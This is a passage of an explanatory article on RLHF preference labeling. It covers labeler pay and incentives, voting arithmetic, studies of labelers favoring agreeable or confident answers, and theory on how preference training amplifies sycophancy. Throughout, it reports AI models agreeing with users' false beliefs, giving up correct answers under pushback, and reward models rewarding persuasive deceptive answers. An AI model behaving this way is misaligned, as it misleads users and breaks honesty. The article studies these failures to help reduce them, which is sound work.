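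One anonymous account can't show how common these practices are, but other workers have made similar complaints. Bianet reports that the labeling company Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid waiting time. Its competitor Surge AI faces unproven class-action claims of wage theft. According to Dagens PS, one worker says a platform closed their account over alleged cheating, which the worker denies, and left $3,000 of work unpaid.

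None of these accounts measures the effect on the labels, but the pay rules can give labelers a reason to rush. Suppose pay for a task stops after five minutes, and in the fourth minute a labeler realizes that one answer depends on a source they haven't checked. Reading the source would mean unpaid work, so the labeler has a reason to pick whichever answer looks better. Labelers can also save time by asking a chatbot. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI this way.

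### What a budget buys when errors are random

Whether a developer should buy many cheap labels or a few expensive ones depends partly on how many votes it takes to settle a comparison. Suppose several labelers judge the same comparison independently, and each picks the true answer with probability p. Count a vote for the true answer as +1 and a vote for the false one as −1. The average vote is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. After n votes, the expected total is n(2p − 1), while chance typically moves the total up or down by no more than about √n. The expected total exceeds this scatter once n is larger than 1/(2p − 1)², so the number of votes needed grows in proportion to that quantity.

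Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that if p is above 50%, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−n(2p − 1)²/2).

A $0.50 label might be right 65% of the time, and a $20 label 90% of the time. The accuracies are illustrative, but the prices are close to those in the table for a one-minute judgment by an average trainer and a 12-minute judgment by an average expert.

| | $0.50 label | $20 label |
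|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right (p) | 65% | 90% |
| (2p − 1)² | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Labels for $1,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Labels × (2p − 1)² | 180 | 32 |

The last row weights each label by how much it helps settle a comparison, with a label that is always right counting as 1. By this measure, the cheap labels help about 5.6 times as much per dollar.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound that undervalues very reliable labels, so the real advantage of cheap labels is usually smaller. Calculated exactly, a majority of 17 cheap votes is right 90% of the time, the same as one $20 label. The 17 votes cost $8.50, which makes cheap labels about 2.4 times better value. If the developer buys 39 cheap votes for $19.50, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

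Developers rarely buy dozens of votes on one pair and are more likely to buy one label for each of many pairs. The reward model then averages over similar pairs, so random errors still cancel in much the same way. Cheap labelers may also be more accurate than 65%. In a study by Liu and colleagues, labels that people made without AI tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. If errors were always random, developers would have little reason to pay for experts.

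### What a budget buys when a false answer fools labelers

Suppose instead that the false answer sounds more convincing, and each cheap labeler has only a 40% chance of picking the true one. The majority is then right 35% of the time with three votes, 25% with 11, and only about 2% with 101. The 101 votes cost $50.50, and the developer is almost certain to train on the false answer. Three expert labels cost $60, and if each is right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time.

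The weight (2p − 1)² measures how quickly votes settle a comparison, whether they settle on the right answer or the wrong one. It is 0.04 whether p is 40% or 60%, so a developer can't use it to tell if labelers tend to choose the wrong answer.

Average accuracy can also mislead a developer about whether more votes will help. Suppose cheap labelers are right 90% of the time on half of the comparisons and 40% of the time on the other half. Their overall accuracy is 65%, as in the first calculation, but a majority of 101 votes would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. Overall accuracy would fall to 51%, and the labels would cost 101 times as much.

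A developer can use a few expert labels to look for this problem, even when experts are too expensive to label the whole dataset. For example, the developer could pay experts $2,000 to judge 100 comparisons of one type, such as questions about drug interactions. If the experts are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently of the cheap labelers, cheap labels that are right 60% of the time will match the expert labels in about 58% of cases, and cheap labels that are right 40% of the time will match in about 42%. With 100 comparisons, chance moves the result by about five percentage points, so the developer can usually tell the two cases apart.

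When 5% of the comparisons in the data fool cheap labelers, a random sample of 100 given to experts contains about five of them, too few to reveal much. Experts would be more useful if they mainly saw comparisons likely to fool cheap labelers, but the developer would first need a way to recognize those.

### When more data adds nothing

Work by Liu and colleagues suggests that large amounts of unchecked preference data can add almost nothing to a reward model's performance. They collected public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, many with labels from AI models. Using an early version of the dataset, which held 16 million pairs, they added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data, and the reward model did not improve. When they filtered and corrected the pairs first, results kept improving as they added data. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough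 for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

Random errors alone probably don't explain the result, since they should largely cancel out over 12 million pairs. Many labels may be wrong in the same direction, but the result doesn't prove this. The added pairs may have repeated what the model already knew, and many of the public pairs contained answers that barely differed. The researchers have direct evidence that some labels were backward. They used reward models to identify suspect pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. People who judged a sample of the swapped pairs agreed with the new order 92% of the time.

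Liu and colleagues also tested how much a labeler's working conditions matter. The same people labeled three comparable sets of pairs in different ways. The researchers then used each set to improve the same initial reward model, which had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What labelers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
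| Also search engines, AI models and the full checking rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided labels may be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 is much larger than that difference, which indicates that the money bought more improvement when labelers could check answers. The researchers give a single price range for all of their labeling, so the gain per dollar can't be calculated.

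The benchmarks test whether a reward model ranks answers as people or answer keys do. Some cover factual correctness, so better scores on those probably mean that the reward model ranks true answers above false ones more often. None tests whether a policy trained on that reward model contradicts its own beliefs, so any benefit for honesty can only be inferred.

### Few expert labels and learned proxies

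A developer who can't afford careful labels for a whole dataset can use a small number of them to guide cheaper judges. In a study by Liu and colleagues, people first produced gold labels under the full checking rules. AI models then labeled other pairs, using up to eight similar gold examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the gold ones, and searched for more pairs like those it had ranked wrongly. They ran this cycle eight times.

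In the second stage, nobody labeled anything by hand. The researchers trained another reward model only on the human-verified pairs, then used it with the best first-stage model and the AI labelers to decide which of the remaining public pairs to trust. This left 26 million curated pairs out of 40 million. After eight rounds, filtering and correcting the data with human guidance produced a score of 83, but without that guidance the score leveled off at about 74.

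The paper includes a budget for copying the approach, with assumed prices of $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by gold examples, and $0.01 for a pair that reward models filter automatically. A budget of $50,000 would buy 100,000 gold labels. Split evenly, it would buy 50,000 gold labels and 500,000 AI labels. That split would leave no money for the several million filtered pairs that the researchers suggest it would also cover. At $20 per expert label, $50,000 would buy only 2,500 labels, and labeling 290,000 pairs would cost $5.8 million.

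Experts are scarce in cheaper projects too. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared groups of people who labeled opinions in German restaurant reviews. They paid 30 crowdworkers £9 an hour to label 200 sentences each. They relied on one doctoral student for the expert version of the training data, and derived the labels for a second, simpler task from that student's work instead of paying for new ones.

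Learned proxies apply careful human judgments to many more pairs, but they also spread the mistakes in those judgments. If roughly 100,000 human labels guided the selection of 26 million pairs in the Skywork dataset, there were about 260 training pairs for every human judgment. If the people who wrote the gold labels shared a false belief, or all preferred a confident tone, the reward models could learn it and apply it to millions of pairs that no person checked.

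## Do labelers prefer pleasing or confident answers to true ones?

Labelers usually choose a true answer over a false one when they can tell which is which. But they slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and they miss more factual errors when an answer sounds confident. Researchers disagree mainly about how much of the preference for agreement is a mistake, since users are often right.

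### Answers that match the user's beliefs

Some researchers suspected that chatbots agreed with users because labelers rewarded agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice:

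P(A chosen over B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how much that feature helps an answer win when the other features are equal. The sum takes the place of the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula.

These 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Being truthful also helped an answer win.

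Because truthfulness was one of the features, users being right and labelers rewarding accuracy don't fully explain the result. But the adjustment depends on GPT-4's fact-checking. If GPT-4 missed that one answer was more accurate, the formula could count that answer's win as an effect of agreeing with the user.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also built a test in which they knew which answer was true. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had two answers, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed with the user. To make the second answer as persuasive as they could, the researchers told a model to deceive people and kept the attempt, out of 4,096, that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in all. They had minimal instructions and were not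 allowed to look anything up.

The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The reward model used to train Claude 2, whose helpfulness training used human labels, scored the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest group. When the true answer was only a curt line such as "I don't think that's right," the reward model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time, so a correction apparently needs an explanation to score competitively against a well-written false answer.

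Choosing the false answer in this test probably rewarded dishonesty as well as inaccuracy. The model that wrote that answer was following an instruction to deceive, and Claude 2, a later model from the same company, gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true.

The test may overstate how often labelers make this mistake, because it used the most persuasive of 4,096 deliberately deceptive answers. Answers like these are rare in ordinary preference data. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true.

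### Confident answers that hide errors

Labelers who want to reward truth can't do so if they overlook errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by AI models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5.

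Refusals lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and errors in representing the source material lowered it much less, even though other crowdworkers had noticed them. The experiment can't show whether the people rating quality didn't check for these errors or found them and thought them unimportant.

The researchers also included some texts written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these lower than the matching text more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in the mismatched texts, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression influenced the judgment of facts. If so, asking labelers for a separate accuracy score would be less useful than it seems, because the score would partly reflect whether they liked the answer.

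To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. They looked for each type of error in a sample of 300 answers and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

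The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checks, and they concede that their judgments weren't strictly unbiased. Still, the finding is direct evidence of a systematic label error, which adding more labelers who work the same way won't correct.

Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't establish that labelers reward confidence for its own sake, because better answers may also sound more confident. Answers from models instructed to be cautious got the lowest quality ratings. This doesn't show that labelers dislike honest uncertainty, because the instruction told models to respond as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, so labelers could be penalizing feigned ignorance. When asked how to make sloe gin, for example, one model claimed not to know much about it, although it gave a recipe when it had no such instruction.

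A better test would compare a confident answer with a calibrated one. If labelers preferred the confident version there, their labels would discourage calibration.

### Is the user right?

Agreeing with a user who is right is accurate, not sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues measured whether an answer matched the user's beliefs but did not record whether those beliefs were correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, made this distinction when they graded 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment in which the user had made at least one claim.

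The grading worked in three steps, all carried out by an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, under fixed rules:

1. The grader labels each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. The guidelines give the visibility of the Great Wall from space as an example of an invalid claim.
2. It places each answer on a scale of agreeability from 0, for a strong challenge to the user's claim, to 6, for explicit validation.
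3. It combines the two judgments and flags "inappropriate agreement" if the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

The main measure is the gap between two probabilities:

gap = P(chosen answer is more agreeable) − P(chosen answer is less agreeable)

A gap of zero means the more agreeable answer wins as often as it loses. Ties count toward neither probability, so if the two answers in most pairs are equally agreeable, the dataset will have a small gap even if labelers strongly favor agreement in the remaining pairs. The last column of the table, calculated from the published percentages, removes this effect by leaving out the ties.

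| Dataset | What the grader compared | Chosen answer has more | Tie | Chosen answer has less | Gap (points) | Share won by the answer with more, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Agreeability | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Agreeability | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Agreeability | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |
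| HH-RLHF | Inappropriate agreement | 8.8% | 84.8% | 6.4% | +2.3 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | Inappropriate agreement | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% | +2.0 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | Inappropriate agreement | 6.6% | 86.8% | 6.5% | +0.1 | 50% |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, labelers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. This preference is mild, close in size to the strongest effects Sharma and colleagues found. Labelers in Community Alignment showed almost no preference.

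Bhattacharjee and colleagues then split the comparisons by type of claim. The table below gives the gap in agreeability, in percentage points, for four types.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about moral or interpersonal matters | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
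| Invalid, about moral or interpersonal matters | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of labelers' preference for agreement appears where agreement is accurate. Labelers also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged the user. When only one answer in a pair wrongly challenged the user, Chatbot Arena's visitors chose the other 74% of the time. A developer who tried to remove every sign of agreement from the data would discard these good labels.

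The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is harder to excuse. In one of the researchers' examples of a moral question, a landlord ignored black mold until the user's daughter fell ill, and the user plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several accounts. A good answer sympathizes but objects to the fake reviews, while a sycophantic one describes them as only sharing what happened.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, so they may be judging advice about their own quarrels. Their preference for agreeable answers grew with the harm that wrongly agreeing could do, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the part of a user, the preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited disagreement, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

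The smaller figures may be due to chance. The researchers reported a type of claim if it had more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance typically moves the gap by about seven points, so +3.4 and −2.3 would both be consistent with no preference, while +23.4 would be too large to dismiss as chance.

It is also too early to conclude that Community Alignment's labelers resist flattery. One model wrote all four answers in each set, whereas Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, so Community Alignment's labelers may have had fewer real differences to choose between. Among its American labelers, the preferred answers to invalid factual claims were 10.1 points more agreeable, though this figure comes from only 375 comparisons. Meta also created Community Alignment, and Sheynin, Milli and Nickel worked on both the dataset and the study that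 compares it favorably with the others.

### How far to trust the grader

To validate the grader, three of the researchers judged whether each of 299 answers contained inappropriate agreement. They worked independently, then discussed their disagreements and finalized their labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 answers, or 92% (κ = 0.84). It flagged all 131 answers that the majority considered inappropriate agreement, plus 24 that the majority did not. On another 99 answers, it matched the verdict of five experienced annotators 92 times.

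The gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points depend on a different judgment, whether one answer is more agreeable than the other. The grader's accuracy on that judgment was not reported for either test. When the researchers graded the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs again with two other AI models, any two graders agreed on only 54% to 61% of the pairs (κ between 0.29 and 0.41).

Despite these disagreements, all three graders found a positive gap in every dataset. It ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena, and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would tend to pull the gaps toward zero, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size. Errors common to all three graders are a greater concern. If the AI graders make the same factual mistake as a user, they will label the user's claim as valid and count agreement with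 it as appropriate.

### A narrower case against labelers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation of sycophancy, in which labelers generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. Their evidence supports this conclusion for overall agreeability, since much of the preference is for answers that correctly agree with the user. Treating the whole 10.6-point gap in HH-RLHF as flattery therefore overestimates the problem.

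Crowdworkers in HH-RLHF seem to favor agreement about as strongly when the user is wrong as they do in general, so the small gaps for inappropriate agreement don't show that labelers resist it. The gap there is only 2.3 points largely because the grader flagged both answers or neither in 85% of pairs. When it flagged just one, crowdworkers chose that answer 58% of the time, almost the same rate as for agreeable answers in general. Pairs in which they chose a flagged answer over an unflagged one are fairly uncommon, though.

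The flagged answer may have won some of these comparisons for other reasons, such as better writing or more useful detail. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for such features, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated users who were right from users who were wrong, but neither did both. Doing both would give a better estimate of how much labelers reward flattery itself.

Other evidence also points to a small effect. In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng, Yu and colleagues studied social sycophancy, which is excessive validation of users' desired self-image. According to a summary by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, preferred answers in four datasets had significantly higher rates of social sycophancy than rejected ones, but the differences were small.

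None of this weakens the finding that labelers overlook errors in confident answers. Measuring agreement with the user won't detect confident errors about subjects on which the user has no opinion.

### From labels to a trained model

Neither the share of labels that favor agreement nor the share that are correct determines how sycophantic a model will become. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and the user is right in 900 of them. A perfect labeler chooses the agreeing answer 900 times and the disagreeing answer 100 times. Every label is correct, yet the gap in favor of agreement is 80 points, far larger than any in the study from Meta.

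If a reward model can detect whether the user is right, it can learn from these labels to reward true answers. If it can't, it fits the labels best by always rewarding agreement, which predicts 90% of them. A policy trained on its scores would then tend to agree with a user who is sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this possibility, but they did not test it by training a model on any of the three datasets. Training can also amplify a slight preference, so the size of a gap in the labels is a poor predictor of the model's behavior.

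The researchers recommend auditing preference data by whether users' claims are valid, what the claims are about, and how open users are to criticism. Developers would then reweight the data so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where users need correction. In the example, a developer could rebalance the data so that the user is right in half of the pairs. Agreement with the user would then predict only 50% of a perfect labeler's choices, and the reward model would have to use other features of the answers to predict the rest.

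## How does a slight bias in labels grow into a dishonest model?

A slight preference among labelers can become a strong habit in the model, because preference training raises an answer's probability exponentially with its reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out that this makes a model more sycophantic when answers that agree with a user's false belief earn more reward than answers that correct it, and less sycophantic when they earn less. The size of the change also depends on how strongly the developer optimizes and how often the model agreed with false beliefs before training.

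### How a 62% majority grows

Suppose a user is sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the model can either agree or correct them. Labelers who compare the two answers pick the false one 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that rate into a reward 0.5 higher for agreeing. The reference model agrees 20% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.25 to 1.

Because the optimal policy weights each answer by exp(r/β), training raises the odds of agreeing by a factor of exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 2.7, the odds rise to 0.68 to 1, and the model agrees 40% of the time. At β = 0.25 the factor is 7.4 and the model agrees 65% of the time, slightly more often than labelers chose that answer. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a KL coefficient of 0.25 is a β of 4 in their paper.)

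The table repeats the calculation for reference models that rarely agree.

| Reference model agrees | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 13% |

Moderate optimization barely changes a reference model that is confident in its answer. Shapira and colleagues say that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this claim is too strong for low values of β. At β = 0.1 the factor is 148, enough to take a model from 1% to 60%.

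Developers use values this low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting DPO at β = 0.1 and tuning between 0.05 and 0.5. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO's training steps as heading directly toward that optimum. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that lowering β tends to improve benchmark results, up to a point. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the last column shows where training is heading and is not a forecast.

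The shift can make a model dishonest as well as inaccurate. When a user asks about the wall without offering an opinion, labelers have nothing to agree with and may well reward the truth. A model trained on both kinds of prompt could then answer no to the neutral question and yes to a user who is sure the answer is yes. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests for this kind of self-contradiction.

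### What determines the direction

Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The first theorem of Shapira and colleagues gives the exact change in how often the model agrees:

rate after training − rate before = Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance across the reference model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have a larger exp(r/β) than corrections. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers.

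The proof takes two steps. Under the optimal policy, the average of A equals the reference model's average of A · exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the reference model's average of A leaves a fraction with denominator Z(x). Its numerator is the average of A · exp(r/β) minus the product of the averages of A and exp(r/β), which is the covariance of A and exp(r/β) under the reference model.

The proof also applies to behaviors other than agreement. If A instead marks answers that confidently state an error, and labelers reward those answers because they miss the error, the same formula gives the growth in confident errors.

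Because every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula simplifies to:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the reference model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over corrections. In the example at β = 0.5, with the correction's reward set to zero, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z(x) is 1.34. The change in the rate of agreement is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 20 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 when p is 20% but only 0.01 when p is 1%, so the rate barely changes if the reference model already gives the same kind of answer nearly every time.

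When optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately p(1 − p) · Δ / β, where Δ, the mean reward gap, is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. At this stage, the model becomes more sycophantic if Δ is positive and less sycophantic if Δ is negative.

### From labelers' choices to the reward gap

Only some preference pairs can create this gap. If both answers flatter the user, the label records which one flatters better, and if both correct the user, it records which correction is better. The gap comes from mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. Shapira and colleagues summarize labelers' choices on those pairs in a bias statistic:

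B = average of log( P / (1 − P) )

P is the probability that a labeler picks the agreeing answer, and the average is over mixed pairs drawn from the reference model. B equals Δ if the Bradley-Terry formula describes labelers' choices exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. In the Great Wall example, log(0.62 / 0.38) is 0.49.

Labelers can prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons even when training on their labels makes the model less sycophantic. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Labelers then pick the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs. But the crude answers pull the average log-odds of winning down to −0.09, so weak optimization makes the model slightly less sycophantic. This is another reason why the percentages from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena aren't enough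 to predict how a trained model will behave.

Labelers' choices don't always fit the Bradley-Terry formula. For those cases, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

Δ ≥ B − ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all of these probabilities, true and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.5 and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the result guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below 4.5 percentage points. The researchers also construct a set of four answers where the prediction fails. Labelers' choices form a circle, as some did in the Cheems dataset, and B is 0.32, yet the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

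Sycophancy can also spread without any mixed pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses DPO data in which a more sycophantic model wrote the chosen answers and a less sycophantic one wrote the rejected answers. The researchers found no overt sycophantic agreement in the data, but the model trained on it with DPO still picked up the habit. SFT on the chosen answers alone transferred much less of it. An audit of mixed pairs would miss this route. Shapira and colleagues' theory doesn't cover it either, because it treats each prompt separately and can't represent a habit carried from one prompt to another.

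### How a few extreme rewards can reverse the result

The mean gap becomes less informative as optimization gets stronger, because lowering β makes exp(r/β) give more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose corrections get a reward of 1 and 99% of agreeing answers get 0, but the remaining 1% are so persuasive that they get 5. The mean gap, agreeing minus correcting, is −0.95. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, optimization at first lowers that rate, to 14% at β = 2. The rate is back up to 19% at β = 1 and reaches 88% at β = 0.5, where nearly all the agreeing answers are the persuasive ones.

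Shapira and colleagues give an opposite example, in which a few corrections with very high rewards eventually make the model less sycophantic. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar case with three answers. The model gives each of the two better answers with 49% probability and the worst with 2%, but the worst has the highest reward because the reward partly measures something irrelevant. Reward and quality are still positively correlated across the model's ordinary output, so a developer who checked a sample of answers could easily miss the problem.

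### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement, using questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

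Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so a larger reward model didn't help within this range of sizes. On most prompts, corrections had the higher average reward, so weak optimization should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The two instructions may also have produced different styles. If reward models give higher scores to an encouraging tone, part of the gap reflects tone. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, contains no false belief. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that reward models often score agreement higher.

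The second test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With N = 16, an answer at the top of the reward ranking becomes 16 times as likely as it would be without selection, while one in the middle is almost never picked. A larger N made agreement more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap.

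Some match was expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But a different model, following instructions, had written the answers used to measure the gap, so the result shows that the gap has the same sign for ordinary answers. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, and the evidence about training comes from only one comparison, in which a model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. The tests compared answers with the facts, not with what the models represented as true, so any increase in dishonesty is an inference.

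### What the model does before preference training

Amplification requires an initial bias. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished releases. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B," and the researchers recorded how much the claim changed the probability of each option.

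Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of a stranger who is usually wrong. Preference labels can't have caused this, because base models aren't trained on them. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects mostly appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models the researchers could test largely kept their answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly.

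In Tülu 3, giving in was most common after SFT, and the preference stage (DPO) reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. This difference is consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which the reward gap can be positive in one recipe and negative in another. Yao and colleagues did not measure the rewards, so they can't confirm that the reward gap explains the difference.

In the same study, OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers at every stage after the base model when the user objected by naming a different option. This is consistent with the calculation for sure models, because p is the probability of agreeing after the user has spoken. A model can be almost certain when asked neutrally and still have a high p once someone objects, so training can still amplify its tendency to agree. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and two-turn exchanges, so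 longer conversations may differ.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by changing the reward. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, training would use r(x, y) − λA(x, y), which subtracts a penalty λ from every answer that agrees. The smallest sufficient penalty is:

λ = max( 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

In the Great Wall example, λ is 0.5 at any β, which exactly cancels the reward gap, so the model still agrees 20% of the time after training. The penalty therefore stops sycophancy from growing but does not remove what was already there. Within each group of answers, the relative probabilities are the same as under ordinary RLHF, so the model keeps what it learned about writing a good correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, this one is closest in KL divergence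 to the ordinary RLHF policy.

The right penalty can depend on how strongly the model is optimized. With the rare persuasive answers described above, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but a penalty of 1.7 is needed at β = 0.5. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, so the researchers suggest a single value that keeps agreement from increasing on average. Agreement could still increase on some prompts if it decreases on others.

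The penalty requires a detector that recognizes agreement. An AI judge or a small trained classifier could do this, but people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards the policy for agreeing in ways the detector misses.

The developer must also know which users are wrong, and finding out takes the same fact-checking that labelers failed to do.

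Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. A language model then gave feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. Selecting the highest-reward answer from a larger set, up to 32, made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward but less under the penalized one.

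Shapira and colleagues say this validates a single penalty for all prompts, but the two methods differ. Opinions about poems are not false beliefs, and Papadatos and Freedman penalized sycophancy on every prompt. Choosing among 32 answers also puts less pressure on the probe than full training would, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their own version.

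Their theorems about labels assume unlimited preference data and a reward model that can fit any pattern, and their theorems about training assume that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, a reward model learns from limited data and makes errors of its own, and optimization can also exploit these errors.

### Reward overoptimization

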